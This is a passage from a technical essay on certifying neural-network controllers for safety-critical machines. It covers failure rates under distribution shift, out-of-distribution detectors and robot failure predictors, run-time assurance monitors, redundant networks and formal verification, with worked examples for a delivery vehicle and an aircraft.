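The choice of test data may also explain part of the regularity. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular datasets for this research contain no shift that would make a network's shortcuts harmful. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a fake-news classifier's performance depended heavily on the type of shift. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.9995 on familiar articles, 0.9922 in a test for a different period and 0.2592 on new topics. Part of the drop on new topics came from a change in the proportion of fake articles, but the score was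 still only 0.69 when the proportions were matched.

Failure rates are also harder to estimate for rare conditions because there are few examples of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that results on validation data, the held-out examples used to choose between networks, considerably overestimated performance on rare groups in the final test. If only two validation images show a rare group, a long search over training settings can produce a network that gets both right by chance.

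Some methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) does this by measuring how often pairs of networks agree. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement ranked networks by their accuracy under shift almost perfectly on two datasets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. A ranking helps a manufacturer choose the best network, but it does not provide a failure rate. *ALSA* (2025) estimates the accuracy itself. Its average error stayed below 10% on every dataset tested, while each competing method exceeded 10% on at least one. The paper also states that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. An error of even one percentage point is too large for the delivery vehicle, where the estimate has to distinguish a q of 0.001 from a q of 0.01.

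### Gradual decline or an unknown q

Lohn's view fits conditions that engineers can vary by degrees, such as darkness, fog or dirt on the lens. They can photograph the same street at ten levels of darkness, measure how often the network fails at each, and estimate the failure rate at the levels in between. Guérin brightened photographs step by step and found the same kind of decline in performance. Treating q as completely unknown in such conditions would waste this information.

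An unfamiliar object, such as a pony, can't be placed on Lohn's scale of distortion, because his altered photographs still showed objects that the networks had learned to name. His curves are also averages over 1,000 photographs, and an average can decline smoothly while the network's answers to individual photographs change abruptly.

Very far from the training data, q may depend more on the street than on the network. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives that, on extremely unfamiliar inputs, the predictions of networks that work from tables of data approach a constant. Their accuracy then equals the share of cases in which that constant is right, which can be very low or even higher than their accuracy on familiar data. If the braking network likewise approached its constant command of 0.04, q would be roughly the share of strange situations that require real braking. That share might be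 0.1 in a district where odd objects mostly stand on the pavement, and 0.9 where they mostly lie in the road.

Setting q to 1 is almost certainly too pessimistic. The robot policies described earlier succeeded in 11% to 72% of their attempts in unfamiliar scenes, and many of their failures would have harmed nobody. But these results are far too imprecise to support a q of 0.001. A decline in the rate of safe commands from 99.9% to 99% would look gradual on a graph, but it would raise q from 0.001 to 0.01, which is ten times too high for SIL 3 in the example with λ = 0.0001.

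The manufacturer can combine both views by measuring q where it can stage the conditions and assuming the worst, a q of 1, elsewhere. If nine tenths of the unfamiliar encounters involve fog, darkness and similar conditions, and extensive tests support a q of 0.0005 for them, they contribute 0.00009 × 0.0005 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is within the SIL 3 limit. The remaining tenth contributes 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 200 times as much. To meet SIL 3 under this assumption, the vehicle must encounter untested situations less than once in ten million hours, which might be credible in a closed warehouse but hardly on a city street.

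## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

The delivery vehicle's manufacturer cannot establish how the braking network will respond to a pony, but it may not need to if the vehicle can detect that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD). The vehicle could then ignore the network's command and switch to a fallback, such as a slow stop, and engineers could base the risk class on familiar inputs, for which they have test results. Hodge and colleagues argue that a system has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), because engineers make safety claims only for that domain.

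An *OOD detector* calculates a score for how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the detector misses a share m of the unfamiliar situations and the fallback always works. The rate of hazardous failures is then

r = r_in + λmq

With one unfamiliar situation in 10,000 hours and q = 1, the worst case, the vehicle meets the limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 3 only if m is at most 0.001. If m is small enough, the unknown value of q matters little.

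### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest detectors use a classifier's own confidence. Suppose the vehicle also has a network that sorts objects into pedestrians, vehicles and posts. The detector takes the largest of the three probabilities and raises an alarm if it is below 70%. A clear view of a pedestrian might give 97%, 2% and 1%, and a pony 45%, 35% and 20%, so only the pony triggers the alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) finds that this score still competes with more elaborate ones. It fails when the network is confident about an unfamiliar object, and ReLU networks can be confident about inputs far from their training data. The braking network has no classes, so its engineers would need another kind of detector or would have to divide the commands into levels that serve as classes.

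Another kind of detector measures distance inside the network. The last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called *features*. Engineers run the training images through the network and calculate the average features of each class and how much the features vary. During operation, the detector measures how far a new image's features z lie from the nearest class average μ. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance* D:

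D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. For example, suppose two features average 5, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image with feature values of 7 and 5.5 has D² = (2/1)² + (0.5/0.1)² = 4 + 25 = 29. The smaller deviation contributes more because that feature normally varies much less. For the braking network, engineers could use one average for all training images or one for each range of commands.

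The third method compares the outputs of several networks. Engineers train, say, five copies of the braking network with different random seeds and run them all on each image. On an ordinary street the copies might return 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For a pony they might return 0.05, 0.10, 0.33, 0.62 and 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.32, which triggers the alarm.

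With classifiers, this method can distinguish an ambiguous image from one that the copies have learned to classify differently. If two copies each give a 50% probability to "pedestrian" and 50% to "post", they agree that the image is ambiguous. If one copy gives 100% to "pedestrian" and the other 100% to "post", the averaged probabilities are still 50% each, but the copies disagree. The detector calculates the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, of the averaged probabilities and subtracts the average entropy of the individual copies. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the ambiguous image and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the disagreement. The method needs several times as much computing power, and it misses any unfamiliar image on which all copies make the same mistake.

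### False alarms

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. To compare detectors, researchers often fix either the detection rate or the false alarm rate and report the other. The *false alarm rate at 95% detection* is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD test inputs. For example, with 1,000 OOD images, engineers set the threshold so that 950 of them score above it. If 500 of 10,000 familiar images also score above it, the false alarm rate is 5%.

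Papers usually abbreviate this measure as FPR@95, but some use the same abbreviation for the measure with familiar and OOD inputs swapped. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and count how many OOD images also pass. Across 14 image classifiers, detectors based on the classifiers' output scores missed over 60% of OOD images on average. A third measure, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, but it does not show how many alarms a given threshold will cause.

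The braking network processes 36,000 images an hour, so even a low false alarm rate causes many false alarms.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 2 seconds |
| 0.1% | 36 | 100 seconds |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the vehicle could hardly move. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 360,000 false alarms in the average of 10,000 hours between unfamiliar situations. A remote operator who had to check them all would probably stop taking them seriously long before a real one came.

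Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the system responds. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.1% per image would produce three in a row only about once in 28,000 hours. But false alarms in consecutive images are correlated, just as misses are, so three in a row will probably be far more common. The rule also delays the response to a justified alarm by two images, in which time a vehicle at 36 km/h travels two metres.

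### Differences that the network has not learned

According to the National Academies, a detector can recognise a new type of object only if the network represents it differently from known objects. Networks learn only the features that their training task requires. If a new object differs from known ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may not represent the difference. More varied training data makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

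Li and colleagues tested a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two largely overlapped. When dogs were the unfamiliar input, a detector using Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also estimated the best result that any detector could achieve from a network's features by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. This gave the classifier information that a real detector lacks, but it still could not separate the two groups completely. With the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of photographs from new classes.

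Real detectors did worse because they also used irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the researchers needed OOD images to choose these features, and choices that improved detection on one OOD collection made it worse on others.

Confidence reflects how easily a network can choose among the known labels, so it can be low for a familiar image and high for an unfamiliar one. Confidence-based detectors separated photographs that each contained several known objects from OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They did no better than guessing on pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the classes.

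Disagreement among networks becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the amount of training data grows. More data leave fewer plausible sets of weights, so the networks agree more often, including on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a method that estimates the range of plausible weights in a network's last layer, and found that it got worse at detecting out-of-distribution images as they added training data.

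Engineers can also train the network to label examples of unfamiliar objects "other". Li and colleagues did this with a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. The network then labelled bottles and cans "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In a separate test, they trained a classifier to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar photographs. This improved detection on most collections of new objects but reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions. Training the vehicle's network this way might therefore help it flag ponies but make it more likely to misclassify pedestrians in fog.

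A fourth approach is to estimate the probability density p(x) of familiar inputs and flag inputs where it is low. Li and colleagues use one-dimensional data to show that even a perfect estimate can be a poor detector. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar values a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density of familiar values is low far from 0 in both directions, so the detector also flags familiar values such as −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A rule that flags only large positive values reaches 0.92, but it requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar values lie.

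Detection has similar limits in theory. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a condition that must hold before a method can learn to detect OOD inputs, and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. For example, if a new situation can produce an image that also occurs in a familiar one, any detector must classify it the same way in both situations and will be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

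Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider the existing theory too pessimistic. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, which roughly requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, which lets the amount vary by case. Several problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable. This is encouraging for designing detectors but less so for certifying them, because an engineer who does not know which case applies cannot tell how much data is enough.

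Detectors can still be useful despite these results. A covered lens is much easier to detect than a dog among cats, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection works reasonably well in practice. But a detector's score on one collection of OOD images is a poor guide to its score on another, and the manufacturer does not know which collection the images from the street will resemble.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

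Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would leave many of a network's errors undetected. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using known labels that marked each image as familiar or unfamiliar. They tested it with two network architectures and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, covering new classes, changed conditions and adversarial attacks. The detector did best with new classes, but in most of those 18 experiments it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Under changed conditions, the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

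The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses depends on how many test images are unfamiliar. If one street image in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on all of these and on 1% of the familiar ones, then a million images produce 1,000 errors on unfamiliar images and 9,990 on familiar ones. Even a perfect OOD detector would catch only about 9% of these errors.

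Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a detector by whether it rejects the network's wrong outputs and accepts its correct ones, a task they call *out-of-model-scope detection*. The ranking of six common detectors changed when they applied this criterion. The criterion also affects how engineers build a detector. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers removed misclassified images from the examples of normal inputs, one type of detector caught slightly more errors, 77% on average instead of 75%.

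Later work adopts the same criterion. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a rejection as correct only if the network's output was wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-assisted aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting the network's errors.

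*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" differently. It builds on guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which distinguishes monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. An image can look normal and lead to a confident output even though the features the network normally relies on are missing. The paper proposes discarding the output in such cases. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean distrusting a command to brake if none of the features that usually cause braking is active. The check cannot catch a network that relies on the wrong features, such as snow instead of a bear.

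Judging a detector by the network's errors also has a drawback, because engineers must know the right command before they can label one "wrong". They can label an image "unfamiliar" without knowing how hard the vehicle should have braked. For a robot, they may have to wait until the end of a task to find out whether it failed.

### Predicting the failures of robot policies

Several groups have tested failure predictors on vision-language-action models. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) combines an OOD detector with a failure predictor for OpenVLA, an openly available model. The study used ten simulated tasks, with 500 runs in familiar conditions and 1,400 under seven kinds of shift, such as a new background, different light or a moved camera. Before the robot acts, the detector classifies the first image and the instruction as familiar or OOD. If they are OOD, then after each action the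 failure predictor estimates the risk of failure from the kind of shift, the robot's movements so far and the policy's internal values.

The detector flagged 84.6% of the shifted inputs and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the familiar ones. It detected every change of camera position but only 61% of the changes in layout. The researchers tested it on tasks withheld from training, but it had been trained on examples of all seven kinds of shift. A simpler detector trained only on familiar inputs reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the first detector.

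OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 shifted runs, so unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of failure here. A fallback that took over at every correct OOD alarm would have interrupted many runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The failure predictor improved as it observed more of each run, which could last up to 220 actions.

| Actions so far | Failing runs with an alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm |
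|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| 30 | 58.1% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 70.7% | 12.5% |

The table counts only alarms active at that moment, whereas a real fallback would take over at the first alarm. If one counts every run with an alarm by the 60th action, the predictor caught 83.5% of the failures but also raised false alarms in 50.7% of the successful runs. The complete system would also never have scored 216 shifted runs for risk, including 45 that failed, because the OOD detector had classified them as familiar.

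Other experiments test a predictor on shifts that were absent when the researchers built it. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the last steps before a failure from the values in one of the policy's hidden layers. Its AUROC was 0.972 under the same black rectangle but 0.689 when the researchers shifted the image sideways or vertically. The higher figure is probably too high because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed.

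The classifier also gave frequent warnings despite its high AUROC. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that only 5% of the steps in unaltered runs would exceed it, and the classifier still averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some may have been justified, because the policy often failed on unaltered images too. But a supervisor who received three warnings per run would have little idea which to act on.

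Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a predictor on runs labelled only as successes or failures. The training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful ones, so nobody has to mark when something went wrong. They report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. With OpenVLA, their predictor reached 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on tasks it hadn't been trained on. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0% to 51.3%.

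With the π0.5 model on another set of simulated tasks, however, the new predictor's score dropped from 85.6% to 71.3%. On a physical arm it scored between 91% and 97%, and withheld tasks lowered the score in only one of two sets. New tasks therefore lower the predictor's score only in some cases, and the researchers could identify those cases only by testing.

Park and colleagues set the alarm threshold by *conformal prediction*. They record how the scores develop in successful runs held out from training, and set the threshold high enough that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should cross it. This guarantee requires the new runs to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that swapping them would not change the statistics. A run on an unfamiliar street violates this condition. The guarantee is also much weaker than a safety standard would require, because the experiments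 allowed false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make such thresholds more reliable under shift by adding distracting objects and reworded instructions to some of the runs used for training and calibration. This improved failure detection in simulation and on a physical robot arm. On the arm, with π0, a predecessor of π0.5, the F1 score averaged over nine threshold settings rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But so many test runs failed that predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still degrade under shifts they did not include, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

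### What a detector adds to a risk class

A detector can improve the risk class of the delivery vehicle, but its missed detections and false alarms both enter the calculation. Let a be the number of false alarms per hour and h the probability that a needless switch to the fallback causes a hazard, for example a stop in front of a lorry. If the fallback always works when the vehicle needs it,

r = r_in + λmq + ah

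With λ = 0.0001 and q = 1, a detector that misses 5% of the unfamiliar situations reduces their contribution from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous failures per hour. This rate is within SIL 1 but 50 times the SIL 3 limit.

The false alarms may be harder to tolerate. At 36 false alarms an hour, the term ah stays below the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ only if fewer than one in 360 million needless fallbacks causes a hazard. The manufacturer can reduce h by using a gentler fallback, such as slowing down, or reduce a by raising the threshold, though that increases m.

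The detector is a safety function, because the vehicle depends on it to reach a safe state. If the vehicle drives ten hours a day, it meets an unfamiliar situation about once in three years, which is rare enough that IEC 61508 would limit the probability that the detector fails when needed. Missing 5% of unfamiliar situations corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and missing at most 0.1% corresponds to SIL 3. By the rule of three, demonstrating the SIL 3 figure requires testing the detector on about 3,000 representative unfamiliar situations without a miss.

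Measuring m is easier than measuring q, because testers need unfamiliar images but don't need to know the right braking command for each, and they can run a detector on stored images without endangering anyone. Such tests may give a convincing estimate of m for fog, darkness and a dirty lens. For objects that nobody has thought of, the engineers have replaced the braking network's unknown failure rate with the detector's unknown failure rate. The detector and the braking network can also fail together, because a detector that uses the network's features is likely to miss a pony that the network represents as an empty road.

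The National Academies find the same problem in detectors that check whether a vehicle is still within its operational domain. If such a detector uses machine learning to recognise fog or rain, its own errors can threaten safety.

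## Limiting what the network can command

An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle, because the airflow separates from the wing and much of the lift disappears. Suppose a neural network controls the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. Its designers cannot predict what it will command in weather that is missing from its training data, but they can add a simple program that limits the elevator's movement so that no command from the network can raise the nose far enough to cause a stall. They can write this program without predicting the network's commands, as long as they understand the wing and the elevator.

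### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call this arrangement *run-time assurance*. It consists of the network, a monitor and a backup controller, and the engineers verify the monitor and the backup by conventional methods. The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The network calculates a command, for example to raise the elevator by 10 degrees.
2. The monitor reads the airspeed and the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and calculates where the command could take the aircraft before the next check.
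3. If the aircraft would stay within a *safe set* of states, the command goes to the elevator.
4. Otherwise the backup controller takes over and lowers the nose. The network regains control once the aircraft is well inside the safe set again.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which the aircraft has not stalled. Suppose the wing stalls at an angle of attack of 15 degrees, and the limits on the elevator keep that angle from rising faster than 6 degrees a second. If the backup needs half a second to stop the rise, including all delays, the angle can increase by another 3 degrees, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 12 degrees. At 14 degrees with the nose rising quickly, the aircraft has not stalled, but the backup can no longer prevent the stall.

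The aircraft starts in the safe set. Every command the monitor accepts keeps it there, and when the monitor rejects a command, the backup keeps it there. The aircraft therefore never leaves the set. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it remains valid after retraining.

A monitor can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, because it relies on assumptions about the aircraft. If ice on the wing lowers the stall angle from 15 to 11 degrees, a monitor that switches at 12 degrees will accept commands that cause a stall. But engineers wrote these assumptions down, so they can check each one and add an ice sensor or a larger margin.

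Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists several things a monitor can check for: unusual patterns inside the network, outputs that exceed fixed bounds, and violations of a safety property of the whole machine, such as leaving a permitted area. In the company's demonstration, a network estimates the position of a taxiway's centre line from camera images to steer an aircraft on the ground. The safety property is that the aircraft stays on the runway or taxiway. A monitor that measures the aircraft's position by other means can enforce this property whether the network has mistaken a crack for the line or failed for some other reason. A detector for unfamiliar images could also trigger the switch, but its miss rate would be unknown.

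Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that where a learned controller commands the actuators, any safety function, such as a monitor, has to sit between the two. He expects it to use the same model of the surroundings as the controller. This would weaken the protection, because neither could respond to a pedestrian missing from that model. Ladkin also notes that the Uber test car in the Tempe collision had an automatic braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which Uber had disabled in favour of its own. A safety case cannot count a disabled system as protection, whether or not it would have prevented the collision.

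### The effect on the risk class

Under MIL-STD-882E, such a protection can move a function whose failure could be catastrophic from the autonomous control category to the redundant, fault-tolerant one, which reduces its criticality from index 1 to index 2. Nagy and Sivapragasam warn that the second category is harder to reach with machine learning, because the network is often the only component that examines the data and makes a decision.

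The effect is easier to calculate with failure rates. Engineers who draw *fault trees*, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, often give software a failure probability of 1 because they cannot justify a lower figure. They can do the same for the elevator network by assuming that it constantly commands a stall. Its commands can then cause stalls no more often than the monitor, the backup or their sensors fail dangerously. If the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, these parts together have to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 3, and the network needs no SIL.

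Engineers must now verify the monitor instead of the network, which helps only if the monitor is easier to verify. A stall monitor compares a few measured values with limits, so testers can check each condition in the usual way. Collins Aerospace asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for stalls, but a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians may itself need a neural network.

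The choice of architecture thus determines which component needs the strongest evidence. According to Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), the aviation literature gives engineers relatively little guidance on how that choice affects safety requirements or makes a system easier to assure.

### Measuring the hazard without the network

Run-time assurance requires a way to measure the hazard without the network. This is straightforward for a stall, because a small vane on the fuselage can measure the angle of attack. The delivery vehicle partly meets this requirement, because radar or lidar can measure the distance to the nearest solid object in its path without classifying it. A simple program can then brake when that distance approaches the stopping distance.

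Such a program might have prevented the collision in Tempe, where both sensors detected the woman early enough. But in Philadelphia, the Ford's combined camera and radar data showed the stationary car too late, so a monitor using those data would have failed along with the main system.

A monitor of this kind also brakes for a drifting plastic bag if the sensors detect it. It responds only to objects in the way, so it does not brake when a road worker holds up a stop sign beside an empty lane.

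Some hazards cannot be measured directly. A monitor could stop the robots that Nagy and Sivapragasam invented from handing a hazardous package to the wrong person only by recognising the recipient, which is the network's own task. The designers could instead make each robot release its package only after the recipient enters a code. An ordinary program can check the code, so a mistake by the network would cause a delay rather than deaths, provided that nobody can take the package by force.

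### When stopping is dangerous

The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. A boiler has one, because the burner can stay off for as long as necessary, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after it lost reliable airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected. He thinks there was "no truly safe way to fly". Pilots in that situation have instructions to hold pitch and thrust steady, and Rushby thinks automation could do the same or better. But once an automatic backup takes over, it cannot disconnect, so it has to cope with inconsistent readings and unforeseen situations. He adds that a last-resort mode must not become an excuse for designers, or a trap that activates by accident.

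Stopping is usually safe for the delivery vehicle at 36 km/h in a city. Suppose the company puts the same network in a driverless van travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) on a main road, with a lorry 40 metres behind at the same speed. The lorry driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 4 m/s², so the lorry needs 1.5 × 25 + 25²/(2 × 4), or about 116 metres, to stop.

| Van's fallback | Van's stopping distance | Result with the lorry 40 m behind |
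|---|---|---|
| Hard stop at 5 m/s² | 62.5 m | The lorry hits the van at about 37 km/h |
| Gentle stop at 2 m/s² | 156 m | The lorry can stop in time |

To avoid the lorry, the van has to take at least 76 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 70 metres ahead, any stop in the lane ends in a collision. Even when the road ahead is clear, the backup has to measure the distance to the traffic behind before choosing how hard to brake.

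A van that has stopped in a fast lane is also in danger, because another vehicle can hit it, as the Ford in Philadelphia hit a stationary car. A better fallback is to steer onto the hard shoulder, but then the backup has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and judge the gaps in the next lane. These tasks need much of the perception that the engineers wanted to keep out of the verified part. The company can either restrict the van to roads where a simple stop is acceptable or accept that the backup may itself contain a network.

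### Time to switch

Even a good fallback can start too late to prevent a collision. At 10 m/s, the delivery vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 3 metres first, so the monitor has to detect an obstacle at least 13 metres away. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead, even a perfect monitor cannot prevent the collision.

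The monitor can deal with this by limiting the speed in advance. With the same delay and braking force, the vehicle can stop within 8 metres if its speed v satisfies

0.3v + v²/10 ≤ 8

The highest permitted speed is about 7.6 m/s, or 27 km/h. The monitor would have to enforce this limit wherever something could hide a person 8 metres ahead, even though usually no one is there. On a street lined with parked vans, the vehicle would always have to drive slowly. A company may be tempted to relax the rule, but each relaxation makes safety depend more on the network's ability to detect the child.

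An aircraft at high altitude has more time. Ladkin notes that control is in some ways easier in flight than on the ground, because a road has obstacles, changing surfaces and other traffic.

### An early limit derived from test failures

Some designers have limited a network's input instead of its commands. In an early experiment reported in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to move a simulated robot towards a goal up to 50 inches away while an obstacle crossed its path. Each second, the robot moved 5 inches forwards or backwards. A run lasted 100 seconds unless the robot hit the obstacle, which counted as a harmful failure. Failing to reach the goal without hitting the obstacle counted as a task failure.

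In 100,000 test runs with random goals, obstacle speeds and starting times, all the collisions occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. The researchers therefore wrote a safety function that replaced any more distant goal with one 37.97 inches away before the network received it. A run still counted as a success only if the robot reached the original goal.

| Result | Without the safety function | With it |
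|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

O'Brien and colleagues say harmful failures fell by a factor of 700. The rise in successes surprised them. With the nearer goal, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then moved forward as far as it could, often past the original goal.

The remaining 0.007% is about seven collisions in 100,000 runs, or one in roughly every 400 hours of operation, which is far too many even for SIL 1. The researchers also chose the limit from failures in the first set of runs and tested it under the same conditions. A second obstacle, or one that changes speed, could cause collisions at nearer goals, and the safety function would not respond because it does not measure the distance between robot and obstacle.

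The same study predicted the network's performance under new mixtures of conditions. The researchers divided the range of goals, speeds and starting times into 1,000 regions, measured the failure rate in each, and averaged the rates, weighted by how often each region would occur in use. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the results for four new mixtures. The method needs at least one test in every region, so it can handle changes in how often known situations occur but cannot predict performance in new kinds of situations. An error of 2 percentage points would also hide a harmful failure rate of 0.007%.

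### A second network as the safeguard

If no simple sensor can measure the hazard, an alternative is to add a second network. Suppose each network misses a pedestrian in 1 image out of 10,000, and the vehicle brakes if either one detects the pedestrian. If their failures are independent, both networks miss the pedestrian in 1 image out of 100 million. At 36,000 images an hour with a pedestrian ahead, both miss about once every 2,800 hours.

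If the second network fails on half of the images that the first one misses, both networks miss 1 image in 20,000, or almost two an hour. The second network then halves the number of failures, instead of dividing it by 10,000 as it would if the networks failed independently.

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) measured this overlap with networks that read handwritten digits. They tested pairs of networks on 10,000 images and accepted an answer only if both gave the same digit. Some networks were convolutional, and others were *fully connected*, a simpler type in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

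| Pair | Each network wrong | Both give the same wrong digit | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| Two fully connected | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| One of each | 0.42% and 1.60% | 0.19% | 1.58% |

If the two convolutional networks made independent errors, they would both be wrong on about 0.002% of the images. They agreed on the same wrong digit about 100 times as often, which amounted to half of the images that the first network misread. Combining different types of network was of limited help, because the fully connected network still repeated almost half of the better network's errors. That pair also disagreed on 1.58% of the images. At ten images a second, a vehicle that switched to its fallback at every disagreement would do so about every six seconds.

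These figures come from clean images of familiar digits and should not be applied to pedestrians. Errors are likely to overlap more on unfamiliar inputs, because two networks trained on the same data have the same gaps. D'Amour's copies shared many of their errors on objects in unusual settings. Training the networks on different recordings would make them less alike, unless both sets lack the same things, such as ponies. A radar that measures distance is a better backup for a camera network than a second camera network, because fewer things can make both fail. Heavy spray or a badly written braking rule could still disable both.

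### Proving what a controller will do

Another way to limit the network's effect is to prove that its own commands are acceptable. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system has a given property for every input in a specified set. A simulation with random inputs tests only individual points, and the network may fail between them.

Formal verification can find faults as well as rule them out. Cofer (2023) reports on a network that steers an aircraft away from other aircraft. The analysis confirmed that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

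A controller's commands affect its later inputs, so a proof about single commands is not enough to show that a whole manoeuvre ends well. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) analyses entire flights. In the first example, a network steers a spacecraft towards another one. It takes four numbers, the position and velocity in a plane, and returns the direction of thrust. Its activation function is a sine, which is smooth.

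The method inserts the network into the equations of motion, so the starting state alone determines the flight. It approximates the state at the closest approach with a polynomial in the starting position. It bounds the polynomial by scaling each variable to lie between −1 and 1 and adding up the sizes of the terms.

For example, suppose the spacecraft's closest distance in metres is 3 + 1.5z − z², where z is the scaled starting position and the limit is 5 metres. The bound is 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5 metres, so the method cannot confirm that the flight is safe. The true maximum is about 3.6 metres. The bound is too high because the two terms in z cannot both reach their largest positive contribution at the same starting position.

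Splitting the range in half removes much of this excess. With a new variable w between −1 and 1 for each half, the polynomial becomes 2 + 1.25w − 0.25w² on the left and 3.5 + 0.25w − 0.25w² on the right. The bounds are 3.5 and 4 metres, so both halves pass. Splitting also makes the approximation more accurate. Evans and Armellin use polynomials of order 4, for which halving the range reduces the maximum error by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

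They apply this to starting positions in a rectangle of 110 by 300 metres. The aim is to arrive with a distance error d of about 5 metres and a speed error s of about 0.01 m/s, which they combine into one number:

L = ½ · [(d/5)² + (s/0.01)²]

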